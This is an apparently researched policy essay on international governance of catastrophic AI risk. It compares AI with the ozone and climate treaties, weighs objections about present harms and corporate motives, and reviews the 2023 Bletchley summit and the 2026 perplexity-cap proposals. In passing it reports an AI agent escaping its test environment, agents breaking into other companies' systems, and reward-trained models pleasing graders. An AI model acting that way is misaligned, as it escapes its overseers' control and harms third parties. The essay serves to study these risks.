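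Substitutes mattered even more. People who bought the gases wanted cold food and working sprays, which chemists could provide with other gases that did much less harm to the ozone layer, though some turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont could expect to sell the replacements. The most capable AI models have no equivalent substitute, because the abilities that make them dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. Narrow AI could replace them for some purposes. AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins without raising fears that it will escape human control. But narrow AI can't replace an agent that runs an office's accounts, answers its letters and writes its software.

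The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive. Members had to stop importing ozone-depleting gases from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to refuse some products that contained them. The countries that control chipmaking machines could restrict trade in AI chips with non-members in the same way. They would have far more trouble restricting AI services, which cross borders as data.

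Poorer countries faced penalties but also received help. They had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay the additional costs of switching. China and India joined within two years. The UN panel mentions a Global Fund on AI that Guterres has proposed, but its purpose is to spread access to AI, and nobody has tied the money to limits. An offer of money in exchange for limits might appeal to many governments, but it would do little to persuade China, which wants to catch up with the leader and has ample funds.

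The balance of costs and benefits was also unusually favourable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that even if the United States acted alone in cutting ozone-depleting gases, it would gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. The leading country therefore had reason to act whatever others did, so there was no prisoner's dilemma. A government that judged AI risk to be high enough would also have reason to act alone, but the US government currently sees large costs in restraint and doubts the benefits.

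Checking was easier too. The protocol limits each country's consumption, which it defines as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol weights each gas by the ozone that a tonne destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8, so a country can cut whichever gas is cheapest to cut. Monitoring the air also reveals violations, because the gases end up there, but it could not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

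The feature most worth copying is probably the procedure for changing the limits. In 1987 governments promised only to halve their use of the main gases by 1998, which would not have saved the ozone layer. But the protocol lets a large majority of members tighten the schedule for gases already on the list, and the change binds everyone after about six months without new ratification. By 1992 the rich countries had agreed to stop production almost completely by 1996. An AI treaty with a similar procedure could start with a crude limit and adjust it as tests improve, which would address much of the worry about setting the wrong limit. But great powers may well refuse to let others outvote them on AI, which they value much more than refrigerants.

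### Climate diplomacy as a standard and as a warning

Climate change lacks most of the advantages that helped with ozone. Nearly every business and household causes some emissions, fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, and for a long time the substitutes were expensive. The results are correspondingly poor. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by roughly two-thirds since the IPCC's first report in 1990. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. Even if all countries kept their pledges, warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C, well above the limit they agreed to in Paris.

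Governments approved the IPCC's summaries line by line for more than thirty years while emissions kept rising, so agreement on the facts does not ensure action. This is a worrying precedent for proposals to address a possible AI catastrophe with an IPCC for AI, particularly as the AI bodies have weaker evidence and governments do not approve their reports.

Climate diplomacy has had some success, though. Expected warming has fallen from the 3 to 3.5°C projected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Much of that fall is due to cheap solar panels and batteries, which government subsidies helped to make cheap. Countries also report their emissions under common rules and meet every year, and some money goes to poorer countries. Under a comparable system for AI, every state that hosts a frontier developer would report the dangerous abilities of that developer's models by an agreed method,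 which would be a big improvement on voluntary company reports.

Climate change is a poor guide for AI because it moves more slowly. Carbon dioxide accumulates gradually, so a country that sets a weak target can set a better one five years later and still prevent some of the harm. Over the same five years, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would grow nearly four-hundredfold, even at the older, slower pace of progress.

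## Objections about priorities: present harms, poorer countries and company interests

An AI agreement that moved faster than climate diplomacy would take a lot of ministers' time and public money away from other uses. Premise 4 of the case for urgency is that joint action would do more good than harm, even counting the other work it displaces. Critics doubt this because they expect the burden to fall on people AI already hurts, poorer countries, and companies with no say over the rules.

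### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Two days before the 2023 summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and union federations representing tens of millions of workers among the signatories. They thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation" when algorithms were already getting people fired and police were using discredited methods of predicting crime. They also objected that the summit gave a large role to the companies that build frontier AI and a small one to the workers and communities it affects. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, also stressed present harms in London that week.

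Researchers in AI ethics had objected to the focus on catastrophe since the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of more powerful models for six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* adds wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography to these harms.

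Their argument has four premises:

1. AI already harms people.
2. Governments, researchers and journalists have limited time and money.
3. Talk of catastrophe draws some of that time and money away from present harms.
4. The loss to work on present harms outweighs the gain to work on catastrophe.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two. The third is a causal claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ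 in content but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

| Effect of reading the existential headlines | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
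| AI could cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would matter (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means after correcting for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. If fear of extinction crowded out other worries, the last three rows should show falls. The only fall, 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

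So people seem able to worry about both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction. Similarly, *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate among 1,858 British residents surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020.

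But governments may behave differently from newspaper readers, because a minister who spends a week on pathogens can't spend the same week on unfair benefit decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutions' agendas and funding.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at what politicians did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Private funding also continued. On the first day of the 2023 summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for public-interest work on AI,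 including protecting workers and democratic rights.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims about distraction are largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and we can't infer from a few American examples how much more governments would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, it is the critics who claim that a distraction occurred, and they have produced little evidence of it beyond the summit's agenda. Swoboda and colleagues think that agenda was reasonable for an international meeting, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others.

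The fourth premise depends on how likely a catastrophe is. At the superforecasters' 2.13%, the expected toll by 2100 is about 17 million deaths. Joint action that removed a hundredth of that risk would avoid 170,000 expected deaths, so any distraction it caused would have to do a lot of harm to outweigh the benefit. At a probability a thousand times lower, the same effort would avoid 170 expected deaths, and a single badly designed benefits system might easily do more harm than that. People who call catastrophe a distraction mostly think its probability is tiny or unknowable, so their main disagreement is with the claim that a catastrophe is likely enough to matter.

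Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. The open letter to Sunak said that tackling today's problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Brauner and Chan, who take the risk of extinction seriously, also argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with current problems could help to prevent it. One reason, according to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), is that the harm existing systems do to politics and society can make other existential risks worse. A country whose citizens can no longer agree on basic facts would probably handle a pandemic badly, whatever its cause. Outside audits, incident reports and legal liability would be useful against both a biased hiring system and a model that deceives its testers.

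But the two aims sometimes conflict. Swoboda and colleagues mention cleaning training data, which may reduce bias but do nothing about loss of control. Open weights create a more serious conflict. Many people who worry about the power of a few large companies want developers to publish their models so that everyone can inspect and adapt them. Mozilla, which signed the open letter, has campaigned for openness in AI. People who worry about pathogens want developers to keep the most dangerous models closed. Goodwill won't resolve this disagreement, so governments will have to choose between the two positions.

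The evidence about distraction does not address the complaint about the summit's guest list. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, chaired one of the summit's discussions and reported that inclusion kept coming up as the most important issue. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, wanted more unions, workers and "ordinary people" at later summits. People who have lost a job or a benefit to an algorithm know things about how AI fails in practice that its developers may not. That is a good reason to invite them, even if their experience is little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

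### Whether limits would lock in the lead of rich countries

Poorer countries have a different worry. The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If governments now restrict who can build or buy advanced AI, the countries at the back may never catch up. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the 2023 summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. The argument runs:

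1. A few countries have almost all of the frontier AI industry.
2. International limits would stop the others from building their own.
3. Countries without their own AI would get less of its benefits and have less say over its use.
4. So limits would make an unfair situation permanent.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on the kind of limit. A cap on what anyone may build holds back the leaders while others catch up, but restricting who may have the technology helps the leaders stay ahead. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 allies buy advanced American AI chips with few restrictions and capped sales to most other countries, including India and Poland. The Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply. Governments still have reason to ask which countries a future rule would favor.

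The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a rule about who may have a technology, and India, which refused to join, has called it nuclear apartheid. The treaty promised states that gave up the bomb disarmament talks and a share in peaceful nuclear technology, with particular regard for developing countries. Rich countries have shared the technology to some extent. In the 1990s, the IAEA helped to wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, on Zanzibar's main island by releasing males sterilised with radiation. But all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. The treaty was due to last 25 years, and when members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the states without weapons gave up their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

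A country asked to accept limits on AI might reasonably demand a treaty that expires every few years unless members renew it. That would make the limits less secure, but it would give weaker members something to bargain with at each renewal.

Climate negotiators tried to make their agreements fair from the start. The 1992 convention includes the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that every country should act, but rich countries should go first because they caused most of the problem and can afford more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 put this into practice by setting emissions targets only for developed countries. Months before governments adopted it, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any deal of that kind, and the United States never ratified it. China, which had no target, overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. Under the Paris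 Agreement, every country therefore chooses its own target. Rich countries also promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and reached that figure two years late.

Exempting poorer countries from limits works badly for any danger that one developer can cause alone. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so the world can tolerate an exemption for Ghana, which emits far less carbon dioxide than Germany. But an uncontrolled AI system or a published model that helps people make pathogens would be as dangerous from Accra as from San Francisco. It makes more sense to apply the same safety limits everywhere and vary who pays and who gets help. An exemption would hardly matter now, because no poor country is close to building such a model, but it would matter more as training became cheaper.

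Developing countries have mostly asked for help rather than exemptions. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution proposed by China that calls for international cooperation to build AI capacity in developing countries. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, including computing infrastructure. Developing countries also want a say in how AI is governed. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance.

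Limits on frontier AI need not restrict computing power for ordinary purposes. A thousand leading chips from 2023, at about $30,000 each, would cost $30 million, excluding buildings and electricity. They could run existing models for hospitals and schools or train small ones in languages that big companies neglect. The chips would need nearly eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, so a ceiling at that level would not restrict these uses. An agreement could offer clusters of this size to countries that accept inspection, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology.

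The offer would do little for safety at first, because the countries whose restraint matters most today are the United States and China. It would help more later, when more countries could build dangerous models but would already have a reason to stay in the agreement. The larger obstacle may be distrust, since poorer countries have heard such promises before.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* goes further and asks whose livelihood is at stake in the fear of extinction. It argues that wealthy parties who put existential risk first end up "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and points to the damage misinformation did in Kenya even before today's language models. It does not dismiss existential risk, though, and poorer countries have little reason to. By the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income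 countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine, because richer countries had bought most of the early doses. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI would probably hit the same people hardest. They would bear much of the risk while having almost no influence over it, which is a reason to give them a vote on limits to AI rather than to reject limits altogether.

### Whether companies warn of catastrophe for their own benefit

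Many people find it suspicious that the heads of AI companies say their products might kill everyone and go on building them. The suspicion comes in two versions. In Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial from June 2023, the worry is that talk of all-powerful machines encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The other version is that companies want regulation, because they can afford expensive rules and their smaller rivals can't. Both lead to the same argument:

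1. Companies gain money or influence when people believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. They would therefore warn of one whether or not the danger was real.
3. So their warnings tell us nothing about the danger.

The first premise is not obviously true. Swoboda and colleagues report that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. They also point out that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the danger. Some AI companies do the same. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wanted attention to stay on current problems and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta had commercial reasons for that view, because it was publishing its models' weights and rules against doing so would have hurt its business.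 Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of self-interest would have to discount Clegg's reassurances too.

Suppose the argument succeeds anyway. A warning is evidence of danger only if companies would be more likely to give it when the danger is real. Take someone who starts with a 5% probability of a catastrophe and thinks companies would warn of one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, the probability should be:

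(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7.3%

If companies would warn equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 5%. A warning from someone with a motive to lie provides little or no evidence of danger, but it is a mistake to treat it as a sign of safety.

Most of the case for taking the risk seriously does not depend on the companies' word. Hinton left Google in May 2023, largely so he could criticise it freely. Bengio is a university professor. The AI Impacts survey drew on published researchers, and few members of the UN panel work for the large American companies. Academics can have interests too, since a field that could cause a global catastrophe attracts attention and grants, but they gain nothing from rules that hamper start-ups. A bigger problem is that independent scientists depend on the companies for much of their evidence, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its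 findings.

The companies' mixed record on regulation doesn't fit either version of the suspicion very well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed, which is odd if they want safety rules to hold back rivals. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint would build on recent state laws, including California's SB 53. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it puts little burden on start-ups.

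On the other hand, Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives have backed Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry, and that the committee's biggest donor has been Brockman, OpenAI's president. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune that OpenAI's policy ideas from that April were a real improvement, with good suggestions on audits and incident reports, but he also pointed to the lobbying.

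### The proposals of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Brockman's political donations would not have suggested that he held this position. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

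They want to measure progress by perplexity, which their chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested the week before (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, covers his proposal). A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Perplexity shows how surprised it was by what came next. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the *n* words that appeared, then:

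perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives the words of a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty about each word was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would mean that companies agree not to go below a set perplexity until they can monitor their models well enough.

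Measuring a model's perplexity has an advantage over capping computing power, because better algorithms gradually make such a cap useless. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a ninth of the calculations, the model's perplexity still shows how good it is. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who made roughly this point. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though he knew they would show competitors where the company stood.

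Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's figures in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he doubted that perplexity would work as the basis for a limit. Developers first train a model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Kaplan argues that it therefore misses much of what makes models capable, and that a limit based on it would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its graders instead of doing what people want.

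In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov finds that models with the same perplexity still improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models do overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would lengthen the doubling time of METR's measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, from 3.6 months to about seven, its level before the recent acceleration. Task length would then grow roughly threefold in a year instead of tenfold. This delay would be useful but would fall well short of the limit on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman describe.

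Anthropic also took steps of its own on 30 November. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a speed limit on AI development and delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. At METR's pace, task lengths grow by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. Anthropic also benefits from the delay, because better security protects its most valuable property. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

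These steps are small, but the companies give something up by taking them, and a company that was only pretending to worry would have less reason to do so. The steps also fit the prisoner's dilemma that the companies describe, in which each can manage a short pause but not a long one. A cynic could reply that a few weeks' delay is an easy way to get publicity, and Landymore, who compares Altman's concern to a headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion, clearly thinks something similar.

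The proposal of 30 November is weakest on enforcement. Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. After hearing companies describe their safety policies at the 2023 summit, van Huffelen said it was "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned political leaders and company executives at the same event that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Her warning applies even if the companies are sincere. If the danger is real, a company that stands to lose billions by stopping is a poor judge of when to stop. Altman and Brockman seem to accept part of this, since they write that society must decide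 how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how society would overrule a company that disagreed.

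## What officials signed and said at the 2023 summit

Governments could overrule an AI company that wanted to continue, but they would first have to agree on how serious the danger is. Their first attempt was at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, at a meeting of about 150 ministers, company heads, researchers and campaigners. The delegations had negotiated the Bletchley Declaration in advance, and the British hosts published it on the first morning. It is the only statement about the risks that all the governments there accepted. The hosts also published unsigned summaries of the closed discussions. In the speeches, each official spoke for one government or institution.

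### The text of the Bletchley Declaration

The UK government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons agreed to it: the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Israel. Russia, Pakistan and North Korea were not at the summit. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

The countries defined the frontier much as the British government had before the summit. Narrow AI that could cause harm also counts, so a program that only designs proteins might qualify if it could design a toxin. The countries set the threshold at "today's most advanced models". If "today's" means November 2023, many models that anyone can now download are frontier AI. The hosts evidently wanted the threshold to move, because the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley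 Park* (2023) describes the frontier as constantly moving.

The declaration's best-known phrase is that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, which covers both misuse and loss of control. The countries gave no probability or death toll and did not mention extinction. Most sceptics could sign this, since hardly any think catastrophic harm is impossible. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", but those two words are not in the passage, and an attack that ruined one city would also be catastrophic. The governments therefore accepted half of premise 1, that a catastrophe is possible, but did not say whether it is likely enough to matter.

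The officials were also vague about loss of control. They used the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which could describe a rogue superintelligence or a chatbot that ignores an instruction.

The declaration refers to urgency twice. The countries first affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing" matters such as human rights, fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content. They then turn to frontier AI and call "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of possible remedies "especially urgent". Read literally, they wanted urgent action on present harms and even more urgent study of catastrophic ones. The British government made this sound stronger, announcing, according to the BBC's *King Charles*, that 28 countries saw an urgent need to understand AI risks and manage them collectively.

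Studying the danger first is reasonable when nobody can measure it. But the Declaration is so qualified that it commits governments to very little once they understand the danger.

| What the countries agreed to do | The qualifier |
|---|---|
| Identify and understand frontier risks, and act on them | They will act "as appropriate" |
| Build policies based on risk | Approaches "may differ based on national circumstances" |
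| Cooperate on common principles and codes of conduct | "Where appropriate" |
| Make developers more open about dangerous capabilities | They only "encourage" it, and it should be "context-appropriate" |

The word "appropriate" appears nine times in about three pages. In the first row it qualifies only the promise to act, so a government that studied the risks and then did nothing could say it had kept its word. Diplomats put phrases like these into most declarations, and the United States and China would probably not have signed a stricter one. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative on AI, said the organisers had only ten weeks.

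In Oxford Sparks' *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit*, Robert Trager described the summit's result as principles for cooperation without a roadmap. The signatories gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which suggested to him that governments were sticking with voluntary regulation. He thought voluntary regulation was very likely to be insufficient.

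The Declaration contains no comparison with nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. Climate appears once, in a list of fields where AI could do good. Sunak's office had mentioned pandemics and nuclear weapons when it announced the summit in June, but it is unclear whether the hosts tried and failed to include something similar in the text. On premise 3, the countries agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international" and therefore "best addressed" through cooperation, which is a milder claim than that states must act together.

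Officials also used the word "safety" very broadly. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023) that it stretched beyond catastrophe to human rights, the UN's development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped this meant that governments had seen a fault in the existential-risk framing, but it may only mean that each delegation added what it cared about. The breadth helps explain how countries that disagreed about the danger could sign the same document.

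### What the chairs reported from the closed discussions

Participants spent the first day in eight discussions closed to journalists. The UK government then published the chairs' main points in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), noting that they were not British policy. These points are bolder than the Declaration, probably because no government had to sign them. They are a decent record of what participants said but do not reliably show what any one country thought.

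Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the discussion of loss of control. According to her summary, people could control the AI systems of 2023 fairly easily because the systems needed human prompting, generally failed at planning over time, and could do little in the real world. The summary states that these systems posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI.

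The next point in Teo's summary, and the most radical idea in the summit's papers, is that it "may be suitable" to do more in the near term, including tighter restrictions or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier development. People would keep using existing AI while researchers worked on safety. According to the summary, this would depend on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round the rules, which is the problem of verification.

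This is close to premise 2. Being unable to rule out a harm is normally a weak reason to act, but the participants seem to have thought it a stronger one when the harm could be existential. They hedged the proposal heavily, with "may", "potentially" and "some aspects", and no government adopted it as its own. Still, campaigners had demanded a pause that spring, and by November a G7 government was publishing the idea as something ministers might consider.

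The reassuring half of Teo's summary depends on three limitations, all of which have weakened since 2023. By 2026, AI agents were planning and carrying out long tasks without a person prompting each step, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. This doesn't prove that today's models pose an existential risk, but it gives anyone who found the summary convincing in 2023 reason to reconsider it.

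The group discussing misuse, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, said that models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The group expected the risk to grow and wanted "global and decisive action now". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a session on unexpected leaps in ability. Its members thought future models would keep surprising people, and pointed out that nobody can withdraw an openly published model that turns out to be dangerous.

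Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the session on AI in society, which concluded that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality. This doesn't contradict the claim by Teo's group, in the same document, that current models pose no existential risk, because Teo's group was discussing the survival of humanity and Schaake's the survival of democratic institutions. Anyone counting the officials who accepted "existential" risk at Bletchley Park therefore has to check what each of them meant by the word.

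Other groups discussed who should do what. Donelan's group wanted companies to improve their safety policies "in months, not years", but thought these policies could not replace government standards. McLean's scientists wanted AI systems to have off switches that nobody can remove, and thought developers should have to prove their products safe. Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, led a group on international cooperation, which expected many more countries to host frontier systems within a few years. Its priorities for the next twelve months were a shared understanding of the risks, coordinated research and testing, and spreading the benefits.

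On the second day, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, led a discussion of international priorities up to 2028. According to the UK government's summaries, the discussion's conclusions covered opportunities, public trust and skills, and mentioned risks only in general terms. A separate group worried about deepfakes in the coming elections. None of the day's summaries mentions loss of control.

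The hosts' overall summary lists some "more ambitious" ideas that participants agreed to come back to at later summits:

- Governments could turn companies' voluntary commitments into law.
- Above a certain level of capability, they could presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, so that it had to pass through "gates" before release.
- They could test models early in training as well as before and after release.
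- They could set limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its operators.

Any of these would have done more to limit frontier AI than the Declaration did. The UK government also reports "a range of views" about which risks should come first, and a wish to tackle present harms with the same urgency as frontier risks. The Declaration had called the study of frontier risks "especially" urgent, so the summit's papers did not settle the order of priorities.

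### Sunak, Donelan and King Charles

Sunak gave his main speech on the subject on 26 October, the week before the summit. He read out the one-sentence statement on extinction and said people did not need to be "losing sleep over" this risk for now. He counted complete loss of control over AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He still thought leaders had to act, because the consequences would be incredibly serious and so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risk.

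A British newspaper mocked him for telling people not to be alarmist about something that could be as dangerous as nuclear war. He was more consistent than the headline implied. An improbable danger can still have a large expected harm, and people can reasonably sleep at night while their government works on it. But he never said how unlikely he thought it was, and one chance in five would justify very different policies from one in ten thousand.

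He acted on the risk by paying for research and testing. His government had put £100 million into a taskforce, which he said was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. He gave two reasons for waiting to regulate. Nobody yet understood AI well enough to write good laws, and he favoured a presumption towards innovation as "a point of principle". More research could resolve only the first of these.

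His position shifted slightly during the summit. On the evening of the first day, he appealed for action on the risks in time, for the sake of younger generations (LBC, *We owe it to our children to grip AI risks 'early enough'*, 2023). At the closing press conference, he accepted that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary but said this was the time to move quickly without laws (Newswav, 2023). Five days later, the government's legislative programme contained no AI bill, and ministers confirmed that they would "not rush to legislation" (Cooley, *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

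Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, also predicted that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". This was a lot to claim for a non-binding declaration, a scientific report, a testing agreement and a promise of further summits. He had better grounds for saying that people had been wrong about China, both those who told him not to invite it and those who said he would never get its agreement.

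Donelan, his technology secretary, was more willing to act before the argument was settled. In her opening speech she acknowledged a robust debate about whether, how and when the risks would materialise, but said the people in the room had a responsibility to make sure they never did. She spoke of "a duty to act – and act now", and quoted I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, who thought it "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

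Besides citing the ozone treaty, Donelan compared the release of ChatGPT to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. She meant that Sputnik had started an era of scientific progress that led to the moon. But Sputnik also started a race between two rival powers, which the people most worried about AI want to avoid.

King Charles came closest to saying that governments should treat AI risk as urgently as nuclear war or climate change. In a recorded message for the opening session, he described international efforts to tackle climate change and said that people must approach the risks of AI in the same way, with "a sense of urgency, unity and collective strength". Nordot gives the passage in full. The BBC adds that he wanted governments, civil society and companies all to take part, as they do on climate. He was comparing how people should respond to the two problems,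 and did not claim that AI was as dangerous as global warming.

The King also mentioned the splitting of the atom, but as a compliment to the technology. According to Elston (2023), in *King warns of urgent need to 'combat significant risks of powerful AI'*, he listed it with other great advances, including electricity, the World Wide Web and fire. He named risks to privacy, livelihoods and democracy, though he also mentioned predictions that AI could surpass human understanding. A British monarch does not make policy, so the message is better evidence of the tone the hosts wanted than of any commitment.

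### Harris and Raimondo

Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the first day of the summit and joined the summit on the second. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger millions of lives, and that people called such threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. She said the threats were "without question" profound and demanded global action. She then described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures, and a young father in prison after a facial recognition mistake. In each case she asked whether this was not existential for them.

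This is very effective rhetoric, but it makes the word "existential" nearly useless for deciding which risks to address first. A wrongful imprisonment can ruin a life, but governments can correct it, compensate the victim and change the rule, none of which would be possible after an extinction. Harris's practical conclusion, that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum" of risks from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals, does not depend on the word.

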